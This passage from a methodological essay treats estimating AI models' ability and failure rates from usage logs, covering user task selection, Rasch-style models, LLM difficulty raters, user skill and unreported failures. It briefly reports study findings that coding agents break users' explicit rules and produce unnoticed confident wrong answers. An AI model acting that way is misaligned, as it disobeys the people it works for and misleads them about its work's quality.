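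Arieli-Attali, Ou and Simmering (2019), in *Understanding Test Takers' Choices in a Self-Adapted Test*, analysed an experiment in which 583 adults answered 40 general-knowledge questions, choosing one of seven difficulty levels for each. On average, people got 92% right at the easiest level and 16% at the hardest. One group was offered a reward for scoring as high as possible, and the other was told to use the questions to prepare for a test the next day.

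The group preparing for a test chose questions about half a level harder than the group trying to score well, after adjusting for differences in an earlier test. Only 3.4% of the first group chose the easiest level every time, compared with 11.5% of the second. Near the middle of the scale, half a level changes the chance of a right answer by about 7 percentage points. Two equally good models could show a similar difference in failure rates if their users had different goals, for example if one model were popular for urgent work and the other for experiments.

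People also adjusted difficulty less smoothly than an adaptive test does. Arieli-Attali and colleagues review earlier studies in which few people simply chose a harder question after each success and an easier one after each failure. Many changed level only after several successes or failures in a row, and in one study about 60% of choices kept the previous level. Developers using Cursor were also slow to change their tasks after an upgrade.

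Some learning platforms rate both learners and problems with a version of the Elo system from chess. After each attempt, the learner's rating changes by

K × (x − P)

where x is the result (1 or 0), P is the predicted chance of success, and K sets the size of the step. The problem's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K at 0.4, a learner rated 0 who solves a problem rated 0 moves up to 0.2, and the problem moves down to −0.2.

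A learner who chooses hard problems doesn't lose rating on average if the problem ratings are right, because P, the predicted chance of success, is lower for hard problems. But if learners can look at a problem before deciding to attempt it, they may pick the ones they already know how to solve. Their ratings then end up too high and the ratings of those problems too low, since the people who would have failed never tried. An Elo-type rating of AI models and user-chosen tasks would have the same weakness.

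### Estimating the choice along with ability

If selection isn't ignorable, an analyst can try to model how people choose as well as how they perform. Wang, Jin and colleagues, in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, allow for the possibility that more capable people make wiser choices. As Pena and colleagues describe it, the model adds a choice effect to the Rasch formula:

logit of success = ability + choice effect − difficulty

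The statistical model recovered the right values in simulations that followed its assumptions. But on tasks that users chose, ability and the choice effect appear only as a sum. An AI model with an ability of 1 and a choice effect of 0.5 would produce the same successes and failures as one with an ability of 1.5 and no choice effect. To separate the two, an analyst needs more information, such as results on tasks assigned without user choice.

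Another type of joint model gives each combination of chosen questions its own parameters. This can work if students choose one of two questions, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Pena and colleagues calculated that such a model would need more than 900 trillion students for an exam in which students choose 20 of 50 questions.

A more practical approach is to treat each person's tendency to leave questions unanswered as a second trait and estimate it together with ability. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, explains that the central assumption is that, among people with the same ability and the same tendency to leave questions unanswered, whether someone answers a question doesn't depend on whether they would get it right.

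Pohl and Becker found that this approach works when the assumption is true. But when people skipped only questions they would have got wrong, it overstated average ability by 0.93 logits, hardly better than the 0.96 from ignoring the missing answers. Counting skipped questions as wrong removed that bias, but understated ability by 0.93 logits when people skipped because of a general tendency to do so. Measures of how well the model fitted the data didn't distinguish the two cases.

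A more general model, which Robitzsch calls the Mislevy-Wu model, lets the chance of skipping a question depend on whether the answer would have been right. In Robitzsch's analysis of the mathematics results from PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds, it fitted better than the model with only a general tendency to skip. Whether students would have got a question right affected skipping much more on questions that required a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. Similarly, how much people avoid giving an AI model tasks they expect it to fail may depend on the kind of work.

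Robitzsch also warns that countries could manipulate their results if the scoring ignored missing answers, since pupils would gain by skipping hard questions. An AI company could similarly raise its model's estimated ability without improving the model, by steering users away from requests that were likely to fail.

All the methods for handling skipped exam questions need information that usage logs lack. An exam record shows which questions each student saw and left blank, so an analyst can study the pattern of gaps. A usage log has no entry for a task that a user considered giving the model but did by hand, gave to a colleague or abandoned, so the analyst doesn't know how many such tasks there were or how hard they were.

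Compulsory tasks can supply some of the missing information. In simulations by Pena and colleagues, students tended to choose the questions they would get right, and the standard Rasch model made every question look too easy. Making just two questions compulsory for everyone corrected the overall shift. Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, had people answer two questions before choosing one of them, so no answers were missing. For AI models, a researcher could ask users to list the tasks they considered, then also run the model on the ones they rejected.

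Without such data, an analyst can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a log, corrected for rated difficulty, shows that a new model is one logit better than the old one. If users brought each model every task it would have completed and held back at most half of those it would have failed, each ability estimate is at most 0.69 logits too high. The true gain is then between 0.31 and 1.69 logits, so the new model is still better. If users might have held back up to three-quarters of the tasks each model would have failed, the range widens to between −0.39 and 2.39 logits, and the analyst can no longer tell from the log which model is better.

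## Measuring the difficulty of logged tasks

To correct a failure rate for difficulty, an analyst needs a difficulty rating for every task in the log. A logged task usually has only one attempt by one model, which is too little to estimate its difficulty, so analysts rely on substitutes, mostly ratings from a language model that reads the log. Several of these substitutes can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones, but comparing models over time also requires a given rating to mean the same difficulty in each period.

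### Human working time

Johnston and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate task times on Codex. They prompted it to count only hands-on work and to ignore waiting, builds and the AI's running time.

They checked the estimates on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records solving times and gives each problem a difficulty score. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the difficulty score, so they accounted for just under half of the variation in that score (0.69² = 0.48). The estimates were generally longer than the recorded times, as expected, because the recorded times came from very fast programmers.

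Codeforces problems are self-contained, but a Codex request may be one sentence about a large program. The test therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini rates requests whose difficulty depends on the user's files.

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude's time estimates improved substantially when Claude reasoned step by step first. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They mainly tested for "directional accuracy", meaning that more complex tasks should get higher ratings. This supports the claim that software requests (3.3 hours on average) are longer than personal ones (1.8 hours), but it doesn't establish the ratio between them.

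METR (2026) tried a more elaborate method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. GPT-4o summarised what Claude did in each transcript, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the work. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83.

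In an earlier Anthropic test on software tasks from JIRA, a project-tracking tool, the same correlation was 0.67 for people's estimates and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The comparison makes METR's method look better than it should, because Anthropic checked estimates against the actual time the work took, while METR checked them against other estimates.

With METR's slope for Opus 4.6, a threefold error in a task's estimated time changes its estimated difficulty by about 0.6 logits. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a tendency to overestimate only long tasks would not, and 34 comparisons are too few to rule out such a tendency.

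### Schooling, price and complexity scores

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of the schooling needed to understand a prompt by comparing each occupation's average estimate with the share of its workers who have a bachelor's degree. The two rose together. This suggests that the estimates reflect expertise, but a task that requires expertise is not necessarily hard for an AI model. A plainly worded request to plan a wedding for 200 guests may be harder for a model than a graduate statistics question with a textbook answer.

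Anthropic calibrated its freelance-price estimates for Claude Code tasks against job postings, but it still calls the estimates coarse and warns against reading them as literal dollar values. The calibration also can't show whether expensive work is hard for Claude, because a price partly reflects the going rate for the skill.

Anthropic reports that its classifiers for Claude Code agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and Anthropic notes that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish whether the classifications are correct.

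A complexity score is the simplest of these measures. The rater reads a request or transcript and picks a number on a short scale, as in Anthropic's study of its own staff. The score has no fixed unit, so the step from 3 to 4 may add half a logit of difficulty and the step from 4 to 5 may add two. An analyst therefore can't use it in the Rasch formula without first rating some tasks of known difficulty on the same scale.

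### Predicting difficulty from text

Another approach is to train a model to predict a task's difficulty from its text. Researchers first have many AI models attempt a set of anchor tasks and use IRT to calculate how hard each one is. They train the predictor on the text and difficulties of these tasks, then use it to estimate the difficulty of logged requests in logits. They can test the predictor on anchor tasks they kept out of the training.

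Much of the evidence on difficulty predictors comes from exams for people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models trained on questions of known difficulty often made smaller errors than models simply asked for a rating. In one earlier study, predictions also improved when a language model described each question's features and a separate statistical model predicted the difficulty. Even so, much of the variation in difficulty remained unexplained.

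Brant and colleagues then tested ten language models without any such training. The models rated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the ratings with official IRT difficulties, which come from real students' results.

The best rank correlation, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19 points, and none of the ten models did better, even with its best prompt. Llama 3.2 came closest, at 1.40 points, but mainly because it kept its ratings near the middle, and its rank correlation was only 0.10.

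All ten models underestimated how hard the questions were, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points and most of the others by about 1. Adding a constant to o3's ratings cut its typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8 without changing the order of the questions. A constant error like this cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, but errors in the order of the questions are harder to correct.

These difficulties describe students, but AI models' own difficulty ratings only weakly predicted their accuracy in one study. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and attempted each problem ten times in separate conversations. The correlation between a model's ratings and its accuracy was −0.185, so the ratings explained only about 3% of the variation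 in accuracy.

| Model's own difficulty rating | Correct answers | Problems never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 42% |

The models' ratings identified many of the hardest problems but hardly distinguished among the rest. If users moved from problems rated 3 to problems rated 6, an analyst using these ratings would see a large rise in difficulty, even though the models did equally well on both.

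Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, or half a logit, but the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but the ratings show no sign of the extra difficulty. Real requests often contain irrelevant material too, such as old emails or unused code.

Measures based on human judgement have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Newer models whose results were not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder, so the scale applied to them too.

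The researchers then compared these difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. In MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, longer answers tended to go with easier questions instead (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 in MATH.

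Human measures can still be useful for logs despite these results. Questions within one benchmark are fairly similar, while logged tasks range from a few seconds of human work to several days, so even a crude measure can separate the extremes. Success on METR's software tasks, which vary widely in length, falls clearly as the tasks get longer. The findings of Kordi and colleagues are stronger evidence against using human measures to distinguish small differences in difficulty, or applying a conversion from one kind of work to another.

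### When the outcome affects the rating

A rater who reads a whole transcript sees error messages, repeated attempts and an annoyed user, and may conclude that the task was hard. The model's failure then raises the difficulty rating, and anyone who uses the rating to explain failures will blame the task for some of the model's mistakes.

Suppose two models attempt tasks with a true difficulty of 0. The old model succeeds on 50% and the new one on 70%, so their abilities are 0 and 0.85 logits. A rater correctly gives every successful task a difficulty of 0 but gives every failed task a difficulty of 1. The estimated abilities become 0.50 and 1.19. Both are too high, and the old model's estimate rises more because it failed more tasks, so more of its tasks were rated too hard. The estimated improvement shrinks from 0.85 logits to 0.69.

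The error can also go the other way. METR told its rater to count failed or rejected work as zero minutes. This suited METR's goal of estimating how much time Claude Code saved, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for measuring difficulty. If users make ten one-hour requests and the old model completes five, the average rating is 30 minutes. If a new model completes eight of the same ten, the average is 48 minutes, and the requests seem to have become 60% longer.

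Even a rater with no such instruction may give longer estimates when the model produces more. In most of the 34 comparisons, METR's rater gave a longer time than the human did. One likely reason is that agents break work into small steps that an engineer would skip, and the rater has difficulty leaving these out of its estimate.

Measures based on the user's prompts, such as years of schooling, are less exposed to this problem but don't avoid it completely. After a failure, users may paste in error messages or explain the problem in more technical language, which could raise the difficulty estimate for the whole conversation.

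### A request is not the whole job

Users often split a large job into several requests, and how they split it can depend on the model. Suppose a user has a job that would take a person eight hours. With the old model, the user makes eight requests of about an hour each. With the new one, the user hands over the whole job at once. On METR's slope for Opus 4.6, the new request is about 1.2 logits harder than each of the old ones. It really is harder, because the model must now do the whole job without corrections along the way, but the user's job is the same.

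Later requests in a conversation are also hard to rate on their own. "Now do the same for the other reports" looks trivial, but it may depend on everything earlier in the conversation. In Codex threads, follow-up requests had lower time estimates than opening ones. Some follow-ups are small corrections, but others may have been underestimated because their difficulty lies in the earlier messages.

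Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code breaks coding work into smaller API calls, which count as separate tasks in the classification. A change in how Claude Code divides work could therefore change the average difficulty of tasks in the API log even if programmers made the same requests.

The analyst has to choose a unit, such as a request, a thread or a finished job, and rate both difficulty and success on that unit. If the difficulty rating covers an eight-hour job but the success rating covers only its last step, the model will look much more capable than it is.

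Threads are usually more practical, but they are also imperfect. METR's rater judged each transcript separately, so it missed cases where someone gave up on a session and retried the same task in a new one.

### A compressed scale

Raters may also understate the differences between hard tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, tasks harder than a 10 still get a 10, and many raters avoid the ends of the scale. In the ENEM experiment, the prompts that produced the most consistent ratings also tended to bunch them toward the middle.

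This matters most when users give harder tasks to a better model. Suppose the true difficulty of users' tasks rises by 2 logits, but their rated difficulty rises by only 1. If the success rate stays at 70%, each model's estimated ability is 0.85 logits above the rated difficulty of its tasks.

| | True difficulty | Rated difficulty | Success rate | True ability | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
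| Old model | −0.85 | −0.85 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| New model | 1.15 | 0.15 | 70% | 2 | 1 |

Half of the ability gain has disappeared, and the success rate can't reveal the mistake, because it is the same for both models.

The size of the loss depends on how much users adapt. Let f again be the fraction of the ability gain that users match with harder tasks, and let c be the fraction of the rise in difficulty that the ratings capture. Then

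share of the ability gain lost = f × (1 − c)

In the table, f is 1 and c is 0.5, so half the gain is lost. If users had matched only half the gain with harder tasks, a quarter would be lost. If they had kept their old tasks, nothing would be lost, because the whole gain would appear in the success rate. Compressed ratings therefore work well until users start choosing harder tasks, which is when an analyst most needs them.

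Predictors trained to minimize squared error tend to compress the scale even without a ceiling. When the text gives only weak clues about difficulty, they keep their error small by guessing close to the average of the training tasks. Suppose the clues equal the true difficulty plus random noise, and the predictions have a correlation of r with true difficulty. If all the tasks then become 2 logits harder, the average prediction rises by only 2r². With a correlation of 0.69, the figure for GPT-5 mini on the Codeforces scores, it would rise by about 0.95 logits. With 0.37, the best result in the ENEM experiment, it would rise by less than 0.3 logits.

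Anchor tasks can reveal this kind of compression. If two groups of anchor tasks are 2 logits apart and the rater puts them 1 logit apart, the analyst can double the rated differences. But some anchor tasks must be as hard as the new requests, because a rater may be accurate for tasks of up to an hour and give all longer tasks nearly the same score.

### How to rate a log

The safest practice is to have the rater judge difficulty from the opening request and any files that came with it, without seeing the model's reply, the later messages, the date or the model's name. This prevents the model's success or failure from influencing the rating, but it loses some information, such as requirements that the user adds later. Users may also describe a job more briefly to a model they trust, which could make the job look easier.

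The analyst should also have the rater score a fixed sample of old requests again in every period, because raters and their instructions change. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations for its September 2025 report and Sonnet 4.5 for the next one, though it had found that such changes usually have modest effects. Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. When Brant and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight different prompts, its ratings of the same question typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the ten-point scale.

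If the average rating of the fixed sample rises from 2.0 to 2.4 logits, the rater is now rating the same requests as 0.4 logits harder, and the analyst should subtract 0.4 from the new ratings. If the sample has 400 requests and the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of this correction is 0.05 logits. The sample should range from easy to very hard requests and include anchor tasks, because re-rating old requests won't reveal a rater that compresses the scale the same way in every period.

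## How user skill changes which failures occur and get recorded

Even a perfect difficulty rating doesn't account for the user's skill. A user who explains a task clearly and catches the model's mistakes can succeed where another user, giving the same task to the same model, gets nothing useful. Skilled users also notice more of the failures that do occur, so a count of complaints can be higher for them even if the model works better for them.

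### Adding the user to the formula

The Rasch formula needs one more term:

logit of success = ability + user skill − difficulty

When a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, an average user (skill 0) has a 50% chance of success, and a user with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance.

Skilled users also tend to choose harder tasks, which hides the effect of their skill. Suppose two people use a model with an ability of 0, and both choose tasks that fail 30% of the time:

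| | Novice | Skilled user |
|---|---|---|
| User skill | −1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of chosen tasks | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |

The novice and the skilled user have the same success rate, so skill seems to make no difference. An analyst who accounts for task difficulty but not skill would estimate the model's ability at −1 from the novice's tasks and at 1 from the skilled user's. If the two people had used different models of equal ability, the models would seem to be 2 logits apart.

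Comparing results from people who have used both models can help, because their skill affects both sets of results. But someone who switches to a new model after a year with the old one may also have become more skilled, so an analyst can't tell from their log whether better results come from that added skill or from the new model.

An experiment can separate the three terms by assigning models and questions at random. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Because assignment was random, skilled people didn't systematically get harder questions or a better model.

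Skill at working with an AI had a standard deviation of about 0.76 logits, so a user one standard deviation above average and a user one below would differ by about 1.5 logits. On their own, GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and Llama 39%. When people used the models, that gap shrank to about 6 percentage points, or roughly 0.3 logits, which is much smaller than the difference between those two users.

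The correlation between how well people did alone and how well they did with an AI was only 0.34, so an exam result would be a poor measure of user skill.

Simply adding a term for user skill worked fairly well in this experiment. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that some users gained more than others from the AI specifically on hard questions, though they could have missed a moderate effect. In a more detailed analysis, users who were skilled at working with the AI had a somewhat larger advantage on questions that the AI tended to get right.

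The importance of skill may also depend on the product. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study that recruited 59 computer science students, found that coding agents mask differences in background skill. If so, a company that replaces a chatbot with an agent changes both the model's ability and how much the user's skill matters.

### Why fluent users have more failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how users' skill with AI relates to failure. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Their sample has 26,958 English conversations, about 1,000 from each month between May 2023 and July 2025.

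Language models supplied all the labels:

- **Fluency:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for 17 behaviours that suggest skill, such as refining a request over several turns, and 7 that suggest a lack of it, such as passively accepting an answer. It then rated the user's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high.
- **Complexity:** The same model rated each task from 1 to 5 after reading the whole transcript.
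- **Failure:** Three language models marked signs of good or bad quality, and Claude Opus 4.6 used their reports to decide whether anything had gone wrong. A failure is visible if the user gives an overt sign of a problem and invisible if the user doesn't. Some conversations have a mixture of the two.

Potts and Sudhof left two unusual groups of transcripts out of their main analysis, which covered the remaining 20,969. In 4,335 of the excluded transcripts, users tried versions of a viral 2023 prompt for the image generator Midjourney. Another 1,654 seemed to come from someone running an automated agent in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Claude rated 98% of the first group as moderately fluent and 64% of the second as minimally fluent, so including them could have distorted the results.

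Among the most fluent users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least fluent. Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates gives the share of all transcripts with each kind of failure:

| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Transcripts with any sign of failure | 64% | 24% |
| Transcripts with a visible failure | 38% | 3% |
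| Transcripts with an invisible failure | 14% | 21% |

A company that counted only visible failures would record 13 times as many per conversation for the most fluent users as for the least fluent. In the full set of labels, which includes invisible failures, the most fluent users had only 2.7 times as many failures per conversation. The least fluent users had more invisible failures than the most fluent users, despite doing simpler tasks.

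Potts and Sudhof also estimated how each factor relates to success when the others are held constant, counting a conversation as a success if it has no sign of failure. Each step up in fluency raised the logit of success by 0.11, while each extra point of complexity lowered it by 0.52. The three steps from minimal to high fluency therefore add 0.33 logits. But the most fluent users' tasks were also 1.6 points more complex, which subtracts 0.83 and more than offsets the gain from skill.

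The gap between the two groups is about 1.7 logits, so these two effects leave about 1.2 unexplained. Longer conversations could account for most of that, since each extra turn lowered the logit by 0.24 and five extra turns would lower it by 1.2. However, conversation length is hard to control for, because users often write again to correct a failure. A long conversation can therefore result from failure as well as create more chances for it.

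Potts and Sudhof conclude that fluent users are more successful at complex tasks. They point out that fluent users' successful conversations involve more complex tasks than novices' successful ones. That would also be true if fluent users attempted more complex tasks but were no more likely to succeed at each. The estimate of 0.11 logits per step is better evidence, but the effect is small.

The link between fluency and visible failure comes partly from how the labels are defined. When a user corrects the model, the correction counts as a sign of fluency and also makes the failure visible. An equally skilled user who got a perfect answer immediately would be less likely to receive either label. All the labels also come from the same transcripts, so a language model that misread a conversation could get several of them wrong at once.

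### Failures that nobody reports

In a log that relies on users' reactions, an unnoticed failure counts as a success. If users never complain about good answers, then

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures reported

Users may report only a very small share of failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) applied the same failure labels to 100,000 WildChat transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024 and found signs of failure in 63%. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. A log that counted only visible failures would therefore show a failure rate of about 8%, or 13% if it included mixed ones.

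Common invisible failures include confident wrong answers that the user accepts and plausible answers to questions the user didn't ask. The most common type is a conversation that stops without a resolution, but this is harder to identify because a satisfied user may also leave without saying anything.

Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often tell when something doesn't work. Comparing complaints about programming with complaints about creative writing could therefore make a model look worse at programming than it is.

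Users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so they had no chance to object after reading the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Some of the difference between fluent and less fluent users may therefore come from how often they wrote a second message, regardless of what they noticed.

The evidence for the labels is mostly agreement between language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure, and what kind it was, in 94% of transcripts when both used the same summary of quality signals, which they had helped to produce. When each read the transcripts without the summary, they agreed on 86%. Neither figure shows how often both models made the same mistake.

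Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-turn prompts. Failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. This is weak evidence about whether today's users notice failures, because the original users never saw the new answers.

Users may also accept faulty work because they don't inspect it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. It counts a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. An analyst who measured success by the share of code kept would conclude that agents do better at vibe coding.

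An automated scan found that vibe-coded work introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for code that developers and agents wrote together. Developers objected after roughly 46% of prompts in both kinds of session, so the objection rate did not reflect this difference. Baumann and colleagues suggest that developers may keep more vibe-coded work because they look at it less closely, although the agent's output may also suit their needs better.

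Some failures may leave no record. The average success score in these recorded sessions was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and each would have scored zero.

### Judged and verified success

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code measures judged and verified success, so it doesn't rely on complaints alone. For judged success, a language model uses the whole transcript to classify whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. Verified success also requires hard evidence, which can be passing tests, saved code that matches the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

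Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating measures knowledge of the task, not fluency with AI. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert when asking for a script that follows accounting rules they know well.

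Anthropic compared sessions that matched on month, kind of work, subject, range of estimated value, and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

Verified success is 0.8 to 1.0 logits higher for users with at least intermediate expertise, and partial success is 1.1 to 1.2 logits higher. Both gaps are about as large as the improvement from the old model to the new one in the invented example. Most of the gain comes from novice to intermediate users, so working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most of the benefit.

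With a gap this large, a change in who uses a model can noticeably change its failure rate. Suppose 23% of novices' sessions fail and 8% of everyone else's do, close to the figures for sessions without even partial success. If novices' share of sessions rises from 10% to 40%, the overall failure rate rises from 9.5% to 14%, even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

Expertise also affects what happens after something goes wrong. In sessions with clear evidence of trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The same initial mistake by a model can therefore lead to different outcomes for different users.

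Some of the gap in verified success may come from better evidence rather than better work. Asking Claude to check something makes a user look more expert, and if the check is a test that passes, it also provides the hard evidence that verified success requires. Anthropic raises a similar concern about managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation but may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. Better evidence can't explain the whole expertise gap, because partial success also shows a gap and doesn't require hard evidence.

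As with difficulty ratings, the outcome may affect the expertise rating. A bad session can make the user look less expert than they are, which would exaggerate the effect of expertise. But experts may bring harder tasks within the same value range, which would hide part of that effect.

A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Each expert prompt therefore gives Claude more chances to make a mistake, so measuring failures per prompt could make experts look less successful than measuring them per session would.

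### Experienced users and those who left

Users may also become more skilled with practice. In Anthropic's March 2026 comparison, people who had signed up at least six months earlier kept most of their lead over newer users even after further controls:

| Conversations compared | Experienced users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 percentage points |
| Same narrowly defined task | about 3 points |
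| Same task, model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

Adding the remaining controls widens the lead slightly, so differences in model, type of use and country don't seem to explain it. Near a success rate of two-thirds, a 4-point difference is about 0.2 logits, far less than the gap between novices and intermediate users in Claude Code. Time since sign-up is a crude measure of skill because someone can open an account and rarely use it.

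Experienced users could succeed more often than new users even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. After six months, 20% of the more successful half and 60% of the less successful half have left. The people who remain succeed at the same rates as before, but their average is now about 73%. If the next group of new users also averages 70%, the experienced users will seem to have gained 3 percentage points from practice.

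Early adopters may already have been more technical when they signed up, which could have a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and its controls can't remove them because two people with the same task and country can still differ in skill.

Following the same people over time would help. In the example, the people who stayed would already have succeeded 73% of the time in their first month, so comparing their first and sixth months would correctly show no learning. The comparison would still need to hold the model and task difficulty constant, since both can change in six months.

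### How a change in reporting creates a false trend

If users report a different share of failures from one period to the next, the recorded failure rate can change when the true rate doesn't. It can even move in the opposite direction:

| | True failure rate | Share of failures reported | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Same model, users check less | 20% | 30% | 6% |
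| Same model, users check more | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Better model, users check more | 15% | 80% | 12% |

In the second row, the model seems to have improved by almost 0.6 logits, although only the users changed. In the last row, true failures fall by a quarter, but the recorded rate rises. In general, the recorded rate rises if the share of failures reported grows by a larger factor than the true rate shrinks.

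Harder tasks can lower the share of failures that users report. In the fluency study, each extra point of complexity cut the odds that a failure was visible by 37%, with user fluency and conversation length held constant. Each step up in fluency doubled those odds. If users become more fluent and attempt harder tasks, the two effects push the recorded rate in opposite directions.

Experience with a product also changes how people supervise it. In Claude Code, new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If a company counted interruptions as failures, its recorded failure rate could nearly double as its users gained experience.

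Experienced users also more often let Claude act without their approval at each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users may therefore catch some problems sooner but miss others they would have seen when approving each step.

Declines in reported failures are hard to interpret. For example, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counted a failure only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. The failure rate per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, and the fitted trend implies a drop of about 12 failures per 100 messages over that period.

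The failure rate may have fallen because agents improved, but developers also moved from agents built into code editors to agents that run from the command line. Editor sessions had about 13 failures per 100 messages, and command-line sessions had about 5. Even a complete switch would lower the rate by only about 8 failures per 100 messages, which is less than the whole drop, so rates within the two groups must also have fallen.

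Changes in what developers report may explain part of the rest. Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule than when it makes a small coding error they can fix themselves. Over the period, faulty code became a smaller share of the recorded failures and broken rules a larger one. This would happen if agents got better at writing code, but also if developers more often fixed small errors without comment.

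Using a language model to find failures only partly solves the problem. Potts and Sudhof think their labels are reliable partly because the models that supplied them were much more capable than the ones in the transcripts. If an analyst keeps the same rater while the rated models improve, the rater may miss more of their mistakes, which would make the recorded failure rate fall faster than the true rate. Switching to a stronger rater can have the opposite effect, unless the new rater also relabels the old transcripts.

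An analyst can check for a false trend by drawing a random sample of conversations from each period and having the same experts check them all for failures without knowing the dates. With 400 conversations per period and a true failure rate of 20%, each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The analyst can also use these samples to compare the share of failures that users reported in each period.

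## Comparing models on the same tasks

If both models get the same tasks, an analyst can compare them without rating difficulty or modelling how users choose tasks. A company can assign live requests to models at random, give each request to two models, or rerun old requests. These designs make the comparison fair for the tasks in the experiment, but users still choose those tasks.

### Random routing

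In random routing, the company's software sends each task to one of two models at random, without telling the user which. The two sets of tasks then differ only by chance, even in ways only the users know about. On the old task mix from the two-model example, the models would fail on about 9.5% and 4.3% of tasks. With 1,000 tasks each, the gap of 5.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

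The company can randomise requests, conversations or users. If it randomises each request separately, one model may have to continue a conversation after the other has made a mistake. Randomising whole conversations avoids this.

Randomising users between the two models measures the release's net effect on failures. People who keep the new model for months bring it harder work, so in the example their failure rate would end up at 15.8%, while the rate for users of the old model would stay at 9.5%. To compare the models themselves, the analyst can look separately at the first few days, when both groups still bring similar tasks.

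Users often retry failed requests in a new conversation, and these requests are harder than average. If the software picks a model afresh for each conversation, both models get an equal share of the retries. If it keeps each user on one model for a day, the weaker model gets more retries because it fails more often, and these harder tasks make it look even weaker.

Random routing also misses tasks that users don't submit. Because some requests still go to the old model during the trial, users may hold back work that it tends to fail.
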